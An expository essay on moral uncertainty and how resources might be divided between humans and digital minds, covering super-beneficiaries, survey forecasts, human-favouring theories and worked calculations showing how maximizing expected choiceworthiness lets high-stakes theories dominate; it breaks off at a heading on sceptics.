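# How High-Stakes Moral Theories Can Outweigh Human Interests When Resources Are Divided with Digital Minds

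## Digital minds, human interests and the problem of dividing resources

A digital mind is a computer system with experiences or interests that matter morally for its own sake. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether any computer has such experiences now, or ever could. If digital minds are created, they will need energy, hardware and money to pay for both. Humans want these resources too, so someone will have to decide how to divide them.

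Moral theories differ greatly on how to divide resources between humans and digital minds. An impartialist theory counts equal welfare equally, whoever has it, so it might require giving nearly everything to digital minds, because they could turn it into far more well-being. On a human-favouring theory, existing humans, or humans as such, have a special claim that digital happiness does not simply outweigh. A person can be unsure which kind of theory is true and still have to choose a division. A theory on which the stakes are enormous can then determine the choice, even if that person thinks the theory is probably false.

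### Super-beneficiaries

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom introduced the term "super-beneficiary" for a being far more efficient than any human at turning resources into its own well-being. They wanted a politer name for the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster" (1974), an imaginary creature that gains more from every sacrifice than the people making it lose. Nozick meant the monster as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximize total well-being, because the theory seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might build such beings, and they list nine ways this could happen.

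Cheap copying comes first on Shulman and Bostrom's list. Given the hardware, anyone can duplicate a program exactly and almost at once, so population growth that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary written for Arb Research, objects that a large population is not necessarily an efficient one, and the definition requires efficiency. That is correct, but copying matters to a division of resources for another reason. A human who already has plenty gains little from more, whereas a population that can turn extra hardware into extra minds can keep absorbing resources with no obvious limit. Shulman and Bostrom describe such a population's claims to transfer payments as "effectively insatiable".

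A mind with a low cost of living uses resources more efficiently. A digital mind needs no housing, transport or medicine, and computing has historically become cheaper. In Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month would keep ten digital minds going for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Arb Research objects in its commentary, with some justification, that the paper offers little evidence for the underlying assumption beyond the falling price of hardware.

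A digital mind with humanlike abilities might also think thousands of times faster than a person, because computer chips run at clock rates millions of times higher than the firing rates of human neurons. If a life should be measured in subjective time, a mind that experiences a thousand years in one calendar year gets a thousand years' worth of benefit. Faster hardware costs more, and Shulman and Bostrom expect gains to be nearly proportional to spending at first, with smaller gains for the same spending near the limits of the technology. Unlike copying, speeding up a mind benefits one that already exists, which matters for theories on which only existing individuals count.

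The most speculative of the four is hedonic range, the possibility of pleasures more intense than a human brain can produce. The argument for it is evolutionary. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, but no single meal or mating has nearly as much at stake per second, so natural selection would have favored making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. An engineer designing a digital mind would not face that constraint. The Arb Research commentator doubts that maximum intensity can differ between minds, because nobody has a good account of what makes one subject's pleasure stronger than another's. The dispute matters little, because digital minds that needed few resources and ran fast would still be super-beneficiaries even if their pleasures were no more intense than ours.

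### When, and how many

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about the timing and scale of digital minds. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and the remaining four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's.

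The median participant gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will create one eventually. The median probability that one would be created by 2025 was 4.5%, rising to 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Many participants lowered their estimates for later dates to allow for a catastrophe that stops the development of digital minds.

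The growth forecasts matter more for dividing resources. Caviola and Saad asked respondents how long after the first digital mind it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans, where welfare capacity means the capacity to benefit or be harmed in a morally significant way. The median answers were one year to match 1,000 humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. One respondent estimated that a human brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If a digital mind needs about as much computation, a trillion of them would need 10<sup>27</sup> operations per second, and the respondent argued that the world may well have that much effective computing power by the time the first digital mind exists.

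There are good reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040, and if that happens, digital minds are presumably fairly easy to make. The averages are also far longer than the medians. For a billion humans, the average is 89 years, even excluding everyone who answered "never". Caviola and Saad recruited largely through digital-minds research groups and AI safety and policy organisations, so they warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find the subject important.

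The same participants were also asked what share of digital welfare would come, ten years on, from minds with more than 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity. Their median answer was 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero. That share excludes a digital mind with an ordinary human capacity for welfare that costs a hundredth as much to sustain as a human, even though such a mind is a super-beneficiary in Shulman and Bostrom's sense. The survey is therefore compatible with very large digital claims on resources, but it suggests that those claims would come mainly from the number of digital minds and their low cost, and much less from minds with enormous welfare capacities.

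In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), Shiller, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated the number of digital minds rather than their welfare. Shiller counted a system as a digital mind if it shows enough of certain observable traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and an ability to learn, whether or not it feels anything. On that definition, there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95% interval that spans several orders of magnitude. Shiller therefore estimated the number of candidates for moral concern, an unknown fraction of which would have a real claim to it.

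### Why non-utilitarians face the problem too

Once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian would give them everything and let humanity die out when it stops being useful. Shulman and Bostrom argue that ordinary principles of fairness also lead to problems. This matters because most people are not utilitarians and may not feel bound by the utilitarian conclusion.

Their main example is a tax-funded universal basic income for people whom AI has put out of work. Suppose the fund can pay eight billion humans 100 a week each (the numbers are invented). If 72 billion digital minds with an equally good claim are added, the equal stipend falls to 10, and a digital mind may live comfortably on that while a human starves. The government could instead allocate the money by how much benefit each payment produces, but that is worse for humans, because the sum that buys one person another day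 of life buys a digital mind another year. Humans lose out in this example even though the state has only declined to discriminate, without maximizing total welfare or violating anyone's rights.

Shulman and Bostrom see two ways to avoid the result. The state can favour humans over digital minds with at least equal moral status and greater need, or it can restrict how fast digital minds reproduce, which would infringe reproductive liberty if applied to humans. The Arb Research commentary adds that unequal payments need not be unfair. Many countries pay disability benefits that other citizens cannot claim, and few people object, so a state could pay humans more because they cost more to keep alive. This is a good answer to the charge of discrimination, but it doesn't relieve the budget, since every new claimant still draws on a finite fund. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*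 (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) therefore concludes that any universal safety net would soon need limits on AI reproduction.

Voting has the same weakness. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a rule of "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest, and a digital majority could then rewrite tax and property law.

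Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, extend the point to two more families of theory. Many deontologists, who ground morality in duties and rights, accept that any being with a human-level capacity for conscious practical deliberation deserves at least equal rights. If AI systems reach that level, become numerous and want the same things as humans, equal rights alone could lead to large losses for humans. Perfectionists, who value the development of excellent capacities, face a harder problem. If rationality and emotional depth place humans above other animals, it is unclear why a more rational and emotionally deeper machine should not stand above humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong take no position on whether readers should accept these conclusions or reject the principles that lead to them.

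### Views that favour humans

Several kinds of theory do give humans a special claim, and they do so on quite different grounds.

On person-affecting views, the morality of an action depends on the individuals it makes better or worse off. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan was that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, however blissful they would be, and there is a duty not to create them if doing so would harm people alive now. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version also removes any moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, and they expect most people to prefer a milder one that gives existing people extra weight. The Arb Research commentary replies that this objection conflates two claims. One can think it neutral to create happy people without thinking that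 an action is good only if it makes some particular person better off, and the climate example counts only against the second claim. Either way, person-affecting views protect humans only until digital minds exist, because those minds are then existing individuals too and the views no longer favour humans over them.

Partiality towards one's own community does not lapse in that way. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) describes a reason of partiality as one that comes from an attachment a person values for itself, like the reason to save a drowning brother before two strangers. Bernard Williams extended the idea to the whole species. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they mobilize to save them without needing to know anything else about them, and Williams took this "human prejudice" to be a basic reason that needs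 no further support. G. A. Cohen defended a more moderate bias towards keeping existing valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He allowed that a large enough gain can override this bias, so on his view a sufficiently valuable population of digital minds might still take priority over humans.

How far partiality protects human interests depends on who counts as a member of the community. States spend far more on poor citizens than on poorer foreigners, and a government could treat digital minds as foreigners. But as Shulman and Bostrom observe, a digital mind that works as someone's adviser or assistant may have closer ties to that person than a human stranger on another continent has. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, whose book *The Moral Circle* Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review, denies that humans matter more than other beings. He still allows humans to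 put themselves first for now, partly because of social bonds and partly because they are better placed to help those nearby. But if humanity becomes able to sustainably devote most of its resources to nonhumans, he thinks it might have a duty to do so.

On property-based views, humans may keep the resources they own. Many deontologists regard giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and taking other people's possessions to give to whoever would benefit most as wrong. This reasoning protects existing holdings well but offers much less protection for human claims to resources that nobody owns yet, which could be most of what there is to divide. Bostrom and Shulman note that the overwhelming majority of future resources lie in outer space, where present property arrangements offer no stable framework. A related contractarian argument bases the human share on bargaining power,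 and would presumably fail if that power passed to digital minds.

Whether favouring humans in these ways is fair to digital minds is a separate question. These views matter to someone dividing resources now because they are credible and conflict with impartialism.

### Uncertainty about morality, and three policies

This predicament involves moral uncertainty, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) define in *Moral Uncertainty* as uncertainty about what one morally ought to do that would remain even if one knew all the relevant facts. In their example, Alice has £20, which could buy a pleasant meal out or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money can do but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

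A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in a theory thinks it has a one in ten chance of being true. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given theory. Some theories only rank options from best to worst. Others also give the relative sizes of the gaps, so that one option can be slightly better than a second and much better than a third. When theories give these sizes, one can average an option's choiceworthiness across them, weighting each theory by one's credence in it. MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule as the default.

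Shulman and Bostrom wrote that, depending on how a person handles uncertainty about the ethics of creating new lives, the most choiceworthy course might be to spend everything on super-beneficiaries even though the person thinks this is probably not the best use of resources. Or it might be to set something aside for existing humans even though the person thinks spending everything on super-beneficiaries would probably be better. They found the second possibility more plausible, but did not work out which ways of handling uncertainty lead to which result.

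They did describe a compromise. Compare three policies:

- A: all resources go to humans.
- B: all resources go to super-beneficiaries.
- C: 99.99% go to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B, the utilitarian's favourite. From an ordinary human point of view, C may be 90% or more as good as A, by the paper's estimate, because an economy run by digital minds would be orders of magnitude richer than today's, so that even a ten-thousandth of it would be a fortune. Each side gives up very little under C, so making C more likely at the expense of both A and B looks attractive.

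The 99.99% figure is close to arithmetic, but the 90% figure is a guess, and much of the argument depends on it. The Arb Research commentary points out that Shulman and Bostrom never argue for it. Presumably they rely on diminishing returns: once every human has a superb standard of living, more wealth adds little. But the commentary also notes that Bostrom doubted this assumption in the earlier paper *Astronomical Waste*, since a technologically advanced civilization might invent expensive new ways for people to reach very high levels of well-being. If it did, 0.01% of resources would fall far short of satisfying human interests.

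Bostrom and Shulman seem open to human shares other than 0.01%. When they restated the three policies in 2023, they also listed some possible minimum shares. They called the case for each plausible, but decreasingly strong down the list. The most modest was a fantastically good life for everybody. The next was a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources per person, or about 0.0008% in total for eight billion people. Under the most generous, present-day humanity would control a significant fraction of all accessible resources, for example 10%, a thousand times the human share under C.

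### A worked case

Procedures for handling moral uncertainty are easier to compare when they are all applied to one simple case. The numbers in this case are illustrative. In particular, the credences do not come from a survey or represent anyone's considered opinion.

A decision-maker divides a fixed stock of resources between humans, who get a share *h* between 0 and 1, and digital minds, who get the rest. The decision-maker has a credence of 0.9 in a human-favouring theory, on which humans have a special claim, and 0.1 in an impartialist theory, on which they do not.

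On the impartialist theory, the value of a division is 1 − *h*, the share that goes to digital minds. Each additional percentage point for digital minds adds the same value, as one would expect if extra resources are used to create extra minds. The formula leaves out human well-being, on the assumption that digital minds are so much more efficient that the human contribution is negligible. It also assumes that digital lives are good. About a fifth of the participants who answered Caviola and Saad's question on this expected digital welfare to be negative overall, and if they are right, the case for creating more such minds fails.

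For the human-favouring theory there are two versions, because of the doubt about the 90% figure. In the linear version the value is just *h*. Humans with half the resources have half of what the theory values, and policy C, at 0.01%, is nearly worthless to them. In the saturating version the value is

*h*(1 + *k*) / (*h* + *k*), with *k* about 0.0000111.

This curve also begins at 0 when humans get nothing and reaches 1 when they get everything, but it rises almost entirely at the very start. The constant *k* is roughly the share at which humans reach half the full value, about 0.0011% of resources. The chosen value of *k* makes a 0.01% share worth exactly 90% of the full value, in line with Shulman and Bostrom's estimate. The first tiny share of resources is worth about 90,000 times as much on this curve as on the linear one, and humans gain almost nothing from increasing their share beyond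 1%.

| Human share (*h*) | Impartialist value | Human-favouring value, linear | Human-favouring value, saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (policy B) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001% | 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 0.474 |
| 0.01% (policy C) | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.900 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.989 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9989 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9999 |
| 100% (policy A) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The saturating curve suits theories concerned with how well human lives go, such as a person-affecting view or partiality towards humanity, as long as the returns to wealth diminish that steeply. The linear curve better suits a strict property view, on which taking the last tenth of what humans own is as wrong as taking the first. It also suits anyone who shares Bostrom's earlier suspicion that people will find uses for a galaxy.

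Each column of values runs from 0 to 1 on its own theory's scale. The table does not show whether going from 0 to 1 matters as much morally on the impartialist theory as on the human-favouring theory, or a million times more.

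## How maximizing expected choiceworthiness lets large stakes dominate

What the table leaves out is the stakes ratio, *K*: how many times larger the difference between the best and worst division is on the impartialist theory than on the human-favouring one, with both theories on a common scale. Philosophers disagree about how anyone could know *K*, and some deny that such a number exists. For someone who has settled on a value, though, the rule that MacAskill and colleagues defend as the default turns it into a division of resources. The rule is maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). The expected choiceworthiness of an option *A* is

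EC(*A*) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub>(*A*) + *p*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub>(*A*) + … + *p*<sub>n</sub>*c*<sub>n</sub>(*A*),

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the credence in the first theory, *c*<sub>1</sub>(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of *A* according to that theory, and so on for each theory. The decision-maker should choose the option with the highest total.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who wants to give the money to either a malaria charity or close relatives. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, which scores the charity at 1,000 and the family at 10, and a credence of 0.6 in a family-oriented theory, which scores the charity at 40 and the family at 60. The expected choiceworthiness of giving to the charity is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, against 40 for the family. Maximizing expected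 choiceworthiness therefore favors the charity, even though the winner thinks the family probably has the better claim. This happens because the gap between the options is 990 on the impartial theory and only 20 on the family-oriented one.

### My Favourite Theory

One alternative is to act on whichever theory one thinks most likely, a policy called My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, observes that many people already call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to follow that theory. The policy also requires no comparison of stakes across theories. In the worked case, it gives humans everything at any value of *K*, because impartialism has a credence of 0.1 and the rival theory has 0.9. But the policy protects humans only while impartialism is the less likely theory. At a credence of 0.51 in impartialism, humans would get nothing, which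 is less than the ten-thousandth they receive under policy C.

MacAskill and colleagues object that the policy ignores how much is at stake. In one of their cases, Susan is evenly split over whether chimpanzee welfare has any moral value. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and a third is slightly wrong on both. The third looks like the conscientious choice, even though Susan is certain it is not the best, and she would never choose it by following a single theory. Policy C likewise comes second on both theories, so nobody who acts only on a favourite theory would choose it.

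My Favourite Theory also depends on how one counts theories. The 0.9 in the worked case could easily cover several person-affecting, partialist and property-based views. If the decision-maker lists ten of them separately, with a credence of 0.09 each, impartialism at 0.1 becomes the favourite and the human share drops from 100% to zero, although the decision-maker's opinions have not changed. Under MEC, listing them separately makes no difference, because ten versions that assign the same values contribute the same total as one version with their combined credence.

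Gustafsson and Olle Torpman had proposed treating two theories as one only if you are certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of a person who has a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. The versions differ slightly in how much priority they give the worse off, so they count as separate theories, and under My Favourite Theory she must follow utilitarianism even when all 98 oppose it. Gustafsson answers that anyone who thinks the 98 obviously belong together has conceded that there is a natural way to count theories, which My Favourite Theory could use instead. This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't identify the natural way to count.

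Gustafsson nevertheless gave up the policy because of how it handles sequences of choices. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories and is about to read a paper that will raise one of them to 0.6, without knowing which. Either way, they will then choose between a gamble worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a safe option worth 4 on both. A follower of My Favourite Theory always takes the gamble. If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the paper will favour it, so the expected value of always gambling is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, it is also 3.4 on the second theory. Always taking the safe option gives 4. The follower is therefore committed to a plan that is worse in expectation on every theory they take seriously. Each comparison is made within a single theory, so denying that stakes are comparable between theories does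 not answer the argument.

One could instead choose the option most likely to be right, which avoids the problem of counting theories but is just as insensitive to stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* adds that this rule can lead to cycles, in which someone should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### The analogy with ordinary risk

The positive argument for MEC is that people already handle other kinds of uncertainty by weighing probability against stakes. For example, drivers wear seatbelts even though they don't expect to crash. MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to use a different rule for moral propositions. The rule can apply even if moral truths are necessary truths, because it also applies to mathematical truths, which are necessary too. Someone who doesn't know the thousandth digit of π should still be willing to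 pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if that digit is a 7.

People also cannot always tell which kind of uncertainty they have. In another of the book's examples, Sophie is unsure whether chickens are persons, and she does not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what it takes to be a person in the morally relevant sense. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide what to eat. Doubts about digital minds are often mixed in the same way. Someone may be unsure whether a system feels anything, and also unsure whether it would matter if it had goals but no feelings.

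Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson reject the whole approach. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the moral truth, whatever that person believes about it. This may be correct for one sense of "ought", but it gives no guidance to someone who has to divide resources without knowing the moral truth. A more serious limitation is that the analogy supports MEC only to the extent that maximizing expected value is the right response to ordinary risk, which is most doubtful when probabilities are tiny and stakes are enormous.

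### Solving the worked case

In the worked case, let the human-favouring value *v*(*h*) run from 0 to 1 and the impartialist value run from 0 to *K*. The expected choiceworthiness of giving humans a share *h* is then

0.9 × *v*(*h*) + 0.1 × *K* × (1 − *h*).

In the linear version, *v*(*h*) is *h*, so each unit of resources moved to humans adds 0.9 to expected choiceworthiness and subtracts 0.1*K*. These amounts are equal when *K* is 9, so humans should get everything if *K* is lower and digital minds should if it is higher. No value of *K* makes a compromise better than both extremes, and a decision-maker who revises *K* from 8.9 to 9.1 must cut the human share from 100% to zero.

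Compromise becomes possible on the saturating curve. If only policies A, B and C are available, A scores 0.9, B scores 0.1*K*, and C scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × *K* × 0.9999. C is best when *K* is between about 0.9 and 81,000, A is best below that range, and B is best above it. Shulman and Bostrom leaned towards setting something aside for humans, and this calculation supports them over a wide range of *K*. That support doesn't depend heavily on their guess that C is 90% as good as A for humans. If C were only half as good as A, it would still be best for *K* between about 4.5 and 45,000.

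If any division is possible, the decision-maker should raise the human share until the next sliver of resources does as much expected good on one theory as on the other. Setting the two marginal values equal gives

0.9 × *k*(1 + *k*) / (*h* + *k*)² = 0.1 × *K*,

and since *k* is tiny, the solution is very nearly

*h* = √(9*k*/*K*) − *k*.

If this is negative, humans get none of the resources, and if it is above 1, they get all of them. The results below and the credences they are based on are illustrative.

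| Stakes ratio (*K*) | Human share, linear | Best of A, B and C, saturating | Human share, saturating, any division | Human-favouring value of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | C | 1.0% | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0 | C | 0.1% | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 0 | C | 0.009% | 0.889 |
| 100,000 | 0 | B | 0.002% | 0.649 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | B | 0 | 0 |

At first the human share falls slowly, by a factor of ten for each hundredfold rise in *K*, and humans keep most of what the human-favouring theory values. The share then drops to zero at a *K* of about 810,000. This threshold is so high because the curve starts steeply. The first sliver of resources is worth about 90,000 times as much to humans as on the linear version, so *K* must be about 90,000 times the linear threshold of 9 before the human share reaches zero under MEC. Diminishing returns therefore protect humans only up to a finite *K*. If the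 curve were infinitely steep at the start, the share would never reach exactly zero, but it might still be too small to help humans much. For example, if human-favouring value rose with the square root of *h*, humans would get about one part in 50 billion at a *K* of a million.

Lowering the credence in impartialism raises these thresholds only in proportion to the odds against it. If *K* is a trillion, a credence of one in ten million is enough to leave humans with nothing on the saturating curve, as is roughly one in a trillion on the linear version.

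In more familiar cases, stakes ratios are small enough for credences to matter. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. Saving a child's life costs about $3,200, and most people think it would be clearly wrong to let a child drown to keep that sum. They find that this intuition holds if the money buys only a one in ten chance of rescue, but becomes shaky at one in a hundred. They infer, very roughly, that the stakes are between 10 and 100 times higher if Singer is right than if he is wrong, so one should start giving at a credence somewhere between 1% and 10%. This is part of their answer to critics who fear that under MEC a view can win an argument just because it might be right, since one still has to work out how plausible Singer's view is. The answer is much weaker when *K* is a trillion, because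 few people could justify being more than 99.99999% sure that impartialism is false.

### Population ethics and the pull of the total view

Mainstream moral theories can also have stakes this large. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) examine theories about which populations are better than others. On the Total View, a population's value is the sum of everyone's well-being, and on the Average View, it is the average. On other theories, only people who already exist count, or only those who will exist whatever one chooses. Greaves and Ord show that as the possible population grows, an agent who maximizes expected moral value comes to act in line with the Total View, even with very low credence in it.

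Adding one person whose life is good but below the average creates the same amount of value on the Total View however many people there already are. On the Average View, it makes things worse, but the loss shrinks towards zero as the starting population grows, because one person moves the average less. It makes no difference on theories that count only existing or inevitable people. If the starting population is large enough, adding the person therefore has higher expected value than not adding them. Greaves and Ord point out that this reverses the common intuition that such additions improve things when the population is small and make them worse when it is large.

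The other two scenarios concern future people. In one, an action slightly benefits the present generation but might cause human extinction. In the other, present people make sacrifices to settle other planets. As the possible future population grows, the stakes on the Total View grow without bound, while those on every theory that favours present people stay below a fixed limit.

Greaves and Ord also estimate how large the stakes might be. They first suppose that humanity can expect another million years with seven billion people per century, and that present people can reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being. The Total View then favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a theory restricted to present people opposes it, so the sacrifice has the higher expected choiceworthiness if one's credence in the Total View is more than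 about 1% of one's credence in the other theory. For space settlement, they assume 100,000 new planets, each inhabited for 200,000 years by a tenth of Earth's population at half its quality of life. If present people give up a tenth of their quality of life for a century to achieve this, the ratio rises to 100 million to one. Both figures assume that the two theories value a unit of well-being for someone already alive equally. Greaves and Ord concede that the result may not hold under other ways of comparing theories.

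The argument also assumes that each theory specifies the sizes of differences in value and ranks every pair of outcomes without cycles. It further assumes that the value of an outcome does not depend on which outcome is actual, and that the exchange rate between theories does not change as the population grows. Greaves and Ord consider only how good outcomes are, leaving out rights and duties. The argument therefore bears on a person-affecting view of the human share, but someone who thinks it wrong to take what humans own can accept every step and still object to taking it.

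The Total View is not always the theory that dominates, because the stakes also grow without limit on critical-level theories, which hold that a new life improves the world only if its well-being exceeds some threshold. If we consider only these theories, someone with a credence of 40% in the Total View and 10% in a critical-level theory should act like someone with a credence of 50% in a theory whose threshold is one fifth as high. If new lives fall below that combined threshold, a large population becomes something to avoid. This could matter for digital minds, because the way to create a great many of them with the fewest resources might be to give each a life that is only just good.

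Dividing a stock of resources also differs from these scenarios in a way that helps humans. In Greaves and Ord's cases, present people either make a fixed sacrifice or do not. Suppose instead that the stock in the worked case doubles, while humans need the same absolute amount as before to live well. On the saturating curve, *K* roughly doubles and *k* halves, so the formula gives humans half their previous share of twice the resources, which is the same amount as before. Larger numbers of digital minds therefore do not reduce the amount humans receive if they only reflect a larger stock. Greater efficiency does reduce it, because it raises *K* without lowering *k*. A fixed percentage for humans is more vulnerable than a fixed amount, because what policy C takes from digital minds grows with the stock while its benefit to humans levels off, so B eventually overtakes C.

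### Is this a reason to reject the rule?

The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that the Total View implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very well-off people, there is a better, much larger population whose members all have lives barely worth living. Many people reject the Total View because of this. Under MEC, they may still have to act on a very similar conclusion, which Greaves and Ord call the Effective Repugnant Conclusion. Because critical-level theories also have some influence, MEC strictly implies only a weaker version, in which lives in the larger population are barely above the agent's blended threshold. The difference is slight if that threshold is close to zero.

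Greaves and Ord take seriously the idea that this refutes the rule. They compare it with Pascal's Mugging, Bostrom's story of a stranger who promises an astronomical reward to anyone who hands over their wallet. If the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value however unlikely the promise is, which seems absurd. But people sensibly insure their homes even though the chance of ever claiming is well under 1%. Greaves and Ord think their extinction and settlement scenarios are more like insurance, because a reasonable person's credence in the Total View and related critical-level views should probably be at least 1%, and because acting on those views in these scenarios overrides only mild preferences. They regard the weak Effective Repugnant Conclusion as closer to the mugging, because it follows from any non-zero credence. They suggest a limited fix for such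 extreme cases, though they do not think it unreasonable to abandon the rule altogether.

Only half of this defence applies to the worked case. A credence of 0.1 in impartialism is well within the range of probabilities at which people buy insurance. But policy B leaves every living human with nothing, which overrides much more than a mild preference.

### Swamping without tiny probabilities

Swamping and fanaticism are different complaints about MEC, though people often discuss them as one. Swamping happens when one theory's stakes are so large that it settles the decision under almost any credences. Fanaticism happens when a tiny probability of enormous value decides a choice. The lottery winner's decision is an example of swamping without fanaticism, since 40% is not a tiny probability. So is the linear version of the worked case with *K* at 10, where a theory with a credence of 0.1 determines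 the whole allocation. With *K* at a trillion and a credence of one in ten million, the decision is fanatical as well.

Makins treats swamping and sensitivity to stakes as two aspects of the same property. Sensitivity to stakes is the reason to prefer MEC to My Favourite Theory, but when the stakes are large enough, it also produces results that people find unacceptable. This makes swamping harder to fix than fanaticism. A decision-maker could escape Pascal's mugger by refusing to act on probabilities below, say, one in a million, but this would not change the human share when impartialism has a credence of 10%. Reducing the influence of stakes at ordinary credences removes some of MEC's appeal, and every known fix for swamping has a drawback.

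A theory can also lose all influence because it has no stakes. Greaves and Ord describe someone with a credence of 0.999 in a theory on which every option is equally good, and 0.0005 in each of two theories that disagree with each other. Under MEC, this person should choose exactly as if their credence were split evenly between the last two theories. Similarly, someone almost certain that no division of resources between humans and digital minds is morally better than any other would have to choose based on their small remaining credence in theories that rank some divisions above others.

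Infinite stakes cause a further problem. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If that means infinitely wrong, the rule forbids the lie. But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, and then both options have an expected value of minus infinity. If an option also has some chance of being infinitely right, its expected value is undefined. Either way, the rule fails to rank the options, whereas with large finite stakes it gives an answer many people cannot accept. Usage varies, and some authors reserve "fanaticism" for the infinite case.

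### When the human-favouring theory has the larger stakes

Under MEC, the theory with the larger stakes has the advantage, and it need not be the impartialist one. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives an example in which someone can avoid a trivial social awkwardness only by lying. They have two-thirds credence in utilitarianism, on which lying scores 2 and honesty 1, and one-third credence in Kantian ethics, on which lying scores −100 and honesty 10. The expected choiceworthiness is −32 for lying and 4 for honesty, so Kantian ethics prevails with half the credence of utilitarianism.

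Some people may think that humans have a nearly absolute claim not to be dispossessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to represent a nearly absolute duty with finite values, by capping the value of all the good an action can do at, say, 100 and assigning −1,000 to killing an innocent person. No amount of good can then justify an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough benefit can justify up to a 10% risk of killing one. Representing a duty to humans this way could make the human-favouring stakes much larger than the impartialist ones, so that *K* is a small fraction.

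Suppose *K* is 0.0001, so that the stakes are 10,000 times higher on the human-favouring theory. Suppose also that the earlier balance of opinion is reversed, so that the decision-maker is 99.9% sure of impartialism and only 0.1% sure of the human-favouring theory. With linear values, humans get everything, although the decision-maker is almost certain that digital minds have the stronger claim. On the saturating curve, humans get only about 1%, because that share already gives them nearly everything the human-favouring theory values. A human-favouring theory with saturating values can therefore dominate the decision and still leave 99% of resources to digital minds. But when an impartialist theory dominates and each extra resource adds as much value as the last, humans can end up with nothing.

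## Where the common scale of value comes from

Applying MEC to the worked case requires a value for *K*, and neither theory contains one. A theory's numbers determine only the relative sizes of the gaps in value between its options. If, according to a theory, an option is exactly as good as a 50/50 chance of a better or a worse one, its value is halfway between theirs, and enough judgements of this kind determine the relative size of every gap. Multiplying all the theory's numbers by a million leaves these judgements unchanged but changes *K* by a factor of a million.

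Greaves and Ord illustrate the problem with two populations. Population A has four people with an average well-being of 50, and population B has 16 people with an average of 25. Moving from A to B lowers the average by 25 and raises the total by 200. Someone split evenly between the Average View and the Total View might prefer B, because the gain of 200 is larger than the loss of 25. But if they first multiply the Average View's numbers by a million, they should prefer A. To rule out one of these calculations, they need an intertheoretic comparison, a claim about how large a difference in value on one moral theory is compared with a difference on another.

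### The sceptics

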